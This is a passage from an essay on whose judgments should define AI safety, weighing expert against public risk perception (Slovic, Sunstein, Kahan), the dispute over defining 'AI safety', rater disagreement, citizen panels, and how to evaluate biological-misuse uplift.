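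Lower concern can also be justified for one hazard but not for another. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' views with the public's. The public ranked radioactive waste and nuclear accidents among its top five health concerns, but the experts didn't think either deserved high concern. The public was least concerned about indoor air pollution and radon, which the experts ranked high. In the 1992–93 survey, white men rated both nuclear waste and radon lower than white women did. If the EPA's experts were right, the men's lower concern was probably more accurate for nuclear waste and less accurate for radon.

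*Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks*, an opinion column in Scientific American, gives two reasons not to assume that people who are calm about a risk have judged it accurately. The first is that familiarity breeds complacency. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill blamed complacency among executives, engineers and officials. The second is that women and people of color are more likely to be the victims when technologies go wrong. The column cites nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands and the contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. Two groups could therefore rate a risk differently and both be right about the danger to themselves.

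The column also mentions that women are more likely than men to wear seat belts. That is sensible, but it is weak evidence that women judge other risks more accurately. A better test would compare each group's estimates with later outcomes, hazard by hazard. For AI, this is possible for frequent harms, such as fraud or wrong medical advice, but not for human extinction, because nobody could check the estimates afterward.

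More varied groups might also decide better without being more cautious. Adams and Ragunathan found that banks with more diverse boards performed better around the crisis while taking as many risks as other banks. The finding held up in an instrumental-variables analysis, which uses only the differences in diversity that come from an outside factor. The analysis is valid only if that factor affects performance through diversity alone, which is hard to prove.

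### Slovic, Sunstein and Kahan on who defines risk

Slovic argues that accuracy can't settle every dispute over whose judgments are better, because people first have to decide what to measure. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), he writes that whoever controls the definition of risk "controls the rational solution," and that defining risk is therefore "an exercise in power."

Suppose one medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 2% of all users. Another gives it to 6% of a minority group that makes up a tenth of users, perhaps because it understands their dialect poorly, and to 1% of everyone else. The second chatbot's overall rate is 1.5%, so it is safer on average but three times as dangerous for the minority. Which chatbot is safer depends on whether "safer" refers to the average user or to the worst-affected group, and further testing cannot settle that. A developer's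 staff make that choice whenever they pick a measure, often without seeing it as a choice about values.

Sunstein accepts that some deaths deserve special attention, such as those involving great suffering or mainly affecting children. He calls experts who count only the number of lives "genuinely obtuse." But he doubts that ordinary people's fears mostly reflect such considered values. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so they overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from diabetes and stroke. They also tend to overlook whatever isn't in view. Parents alarmed about asbestos came to think much more like experts once they saw what its removal would cost.

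Sunstein also questions whether "dread" explains perceived risk. If people call a risk dreadful because they think it is large, dread is another name for perceived risk, and the two would be expected to go together. He concludes that governments should respond to "people's values, not to their errors," and should usually rely on specialists who weigh costs against benefits.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) reply that values and errors are hard to separate because people's worldviews shape what they believe about the facts. They argue that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express a view of how society should be. If so, using cost-benefit analysis to remove mistakes from the law would also remove popular ideas of a good society.

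They add that experts' worldviews affect their judgments too. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, Kahan (2005) accepts that scientists may know more about the size of a risk, but says they have "no special competence" to decide whether the law should favor equality or hierarchy. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that people committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss the public's views as failures of reasoning.

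A later experiment by Kahan and colleagues supports the claim that skill doesn't protect people from this bias. Participants interpreted a small table of results from an invented study. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. The participants weren't risk experts, so the experiment doesn't show how often experts make this mistake in their own field.

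But even if worldviews distort factual beliefs, those beliefs can still be false. Someone who dislikes what guns stand for may therefore believe that a gun law reduces deaths, but her dislike doesn't affect whether it does. If her worldview has distorted her reading of the evidence, that is a reason to check the evidence rather than treat her conclusion as a value. Worldview also explained only a modest share of people's environmental concern in Kahan's own survey.

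Kahan doesn't think the law should always follow public fears, either. He writes that some people want strict laws on drugs and promiscuous sex because such laws mark drug users and gay people as deviant. He thinks a government shouldn't adopt that aim just because it is popular. He also suggests that the dry language of costs and benefits might calm the clash of worldviews by hiding it, but says he is unsure whether that is a good enough reason to prefer experts.

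Both sides accept that experts usually know more than the public about the numbers, but that policy can't be decided on numbers alone. They disagree mainly about how much of the public's fear is mistaken. Researchers could partly test this by correcting people's factual mistakes and measuring how much of their disagreement with experts remains.

### The dispute over "AI safety"

*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science* by the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, made an argument about AI similar to Slovic's. They observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a new task force on advanced models. As companies and governments set their priorities, Lazar and Nelson warned that the field's mainly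 technical agenda was inadequate. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this approach considers a model's risks together with the wider social systems it belongs to.

For example, a model might summarize patients' records with few errors in a laboratory test. If a hospital then dismisses the nurses who used to catch such errors, patients could be worse off, and no test of the model alone would reveal this. But the example supports hiring people who understand hospitals, not people of a particular gender or race. The editorial's title asks whose terms define safety, but its remedy mostly concerns what researchers study and how.

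Critics of a broader definition of AI safety say it groups unlike harms together. Mike Solana, an executive at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor for *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that preventing the end of civilization is obviously different from making sure AI-generated pictures include enough people from a minority. He thinks the confusion helps activists gain influence inside institutions. He is right that the two harms differ enormously in scale, but he chose a mild example of the second, since biased hiring or poor medical advice can do far more damage than an unrepresentative picture.

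*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) offers a way to avoid this dispute. It defines AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and argues that people should judge each effort on its merits. Someone who accepts this definition could still spend most of a budget on preventing extinction if she thought the danger large enough and the research useful enough. But she would have to compare that research with work on discrimination instead of excluding such work by definition.

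Someone still has to decide what counts as merit when efforts are judged on their merits, so Slovic's point about power applies here too. A small chance of extinction outweighs nearly everything if the aim is to save as many lives as possible, including those of future people. It matters less to someone who thinks developers should first stop harming people who are already disadvantaged. A wider definition allows for both views, but someone still has to choose between them.

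Governments have also used "safety" in different senses. According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination among the harms that safe systems should avoid. Silva (2026) found that most AI developers' published thresholds for stronger safeguards leave out discrimination. The definition of safety can therefore affect which dangers get a formal test.

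*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between people with different priorities, but finds that their hopes for AI overlap a good deal. This fits the finding that many authors publish in both AI safety and AI ethics. People who share these hopes can still disagree about how to divide a limited budget.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue more directly for including outsiders. Technical experts tend to tolerate risks from their own kind of technology, so a debate limited to the most knowledgeable people could exclude those who see the most danger. This concern applies more to AI developers in general than to safety teams, whose members seem to be more worried than most. The researchers also acknowledge that AI's complexity makes it hard for the public to take part effectively, and that people's opinions may change quickly as they learn more.

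### Recruiting by demographics, worldview or exposure

A developer who accepts some version of the case can recruit different people. Recruiting by gender or race is easiest to monitor, but it is an inefficient way to change how worried a team is. With an average gap of 0.3 standard deviations between women and men, a randomly chosen woman is more worried than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time. A manager who wants more worried staff could do much better by asking candidates what they think. US law also generally forbids employers from choosing staff by race or sex.

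The better argument for demographic diversity is fairness. In *Boards with many female directors take as many risks*, Gonzalez, Sila and Hagendorff (2016) conclude from their null result that fairness, rather than economics, justifies gender diversity on boards. The same reasoning applies to AI. If barriers unrelated to the work keep capable women off safety teams, removing those barriers is worthwhile even if no safety decision changes.

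Recruiting by worldview would select for something more closely tied to perceived risk than gender or race. Very few alignment researchers are conservative, and the field might notice different problems if more of them were. But candidates could easily work out which answers an employer wanted, and staff might reasonably object to a political test.

Recruiting by exposure has a stronger justification, because people who face a harm often know things that others don't. A nurse may know which wrong dose would look plausible on a busy ward, and a worker whom software has scheduled for years may know how managers misuse it. Such knowledge is especially useful for red-teaming. Exposed people may also have a claim to be heard because they will bear the consequences. That claim doesn't depend on what they know, since a patient who knows little about a chatbot's faults still has an interest in how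 many faults its developer tolerates.

### Reporting disagreement and asking citizens

Developers can also change how they use people's judgments. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, an answer averages 1 if every rater gives it 1, or if three-quarters give it 0 and one-quarter give it 4. The second case may involve serious harm to a minority, but the average doesn't show this. Publishing the full spread of ratings, along with who gave which ones, would let others see the disagreement and question the decision.

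One possible rule for handling disagreement between groups of raters is to block any answer that most members of some group find unsafe. But suppose a developer divides raters into 20 groups of 20, and 30% of the people each group represents would object to an answer. For about 29% of such answers, more than half of the raters in at least one group would object by chance alone, so the developer would block many answers on which the groups don't really differ. Having more raters in each group would reduce this problem, as would applying the rule only to groups with a particular reason to be affected by the answer.

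Citizen panels go further by asking people to deliberate. Organizers choose a few dozen people, preferably at random. The panelists hear from experts and people affected, discuss the question, and make recommendations. Random selection matters because the most vocal outsiders may not be typical of the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes an attack that some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety insiders condemned. Neither reaction can be assumed to be the public's.

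In principle, a panel addresses much of Sunstein's complaint, because its members can correct their factual errors before they apply their values. But his review describes evidence that discussion can raise people's fear of an unlikely danger even when most of what they hear is reassuring. When people hear conflicting accounts, they tend to move toward the more alarming one. Sunstein therefore doubts that broad participation will always produce good regulation or even increase trust. Organizers could measure the effect of discussion by asking panel members for factual estimates before and after it, and checking whether the estimates moved closer to the evidence.

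Panels need a clear role, too. Stanford Ethics in Society reported from a workshop that much AI safety work leaves out community advocacy groups, but that what their role should be is unsettled. One participant argued that outsiders first need to know more about how developers build models, so that they can find where public involvement would be useful. A panel that sees only a finished model can approve or reject it, but most of the decisions that shaped it have already been made.

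### Questions of fact and questions of acceptable harm

The best of these approaches depends on the question. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a question of fact. To study it safely, researchers could give beginners a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, let half of them use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed. Biologists would need to design the test, and statisticians would need to analyze the results. Recruiting these experts by gender, race or worldview wouldn't make the answer more accurate unless it also brought in relevant knowledge, and a citizen panel would have little to add.

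The result may still leave a decision that biologists aren't specially qualified to make. Suppose 16 of 200 beginners succeed with the model and 10 of 200 without it. The difference is 3 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of about 2 points to an increase of about 8. One person might want clear evidence of danger before restricting a useful model, while another might want clear evidence of safety before releasing it. They can agree on every number and still disagree about the release, just as scientists who held the same view of low-dose radiation chose different safety standards. A citizen panel could help decide how much uncertainty the public should have to accept.

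For stereotypes and demeaning language, facts and values are harder to separate. Whether a picture will hurt the people it portrays depends partly on how they react, so their ratings are evidence, and averaging them with everyone else's can hide that evidence. How much of that hurt is acceptable in exchange for a less restricted chatbot is a question of values. People from the group portrayed should have a strong say, but other users also have an interest in the answer. It makes sense to recruit raters by their exposure to the harm, report disagreement separately, and let a broader panel recommend where to draw the line.
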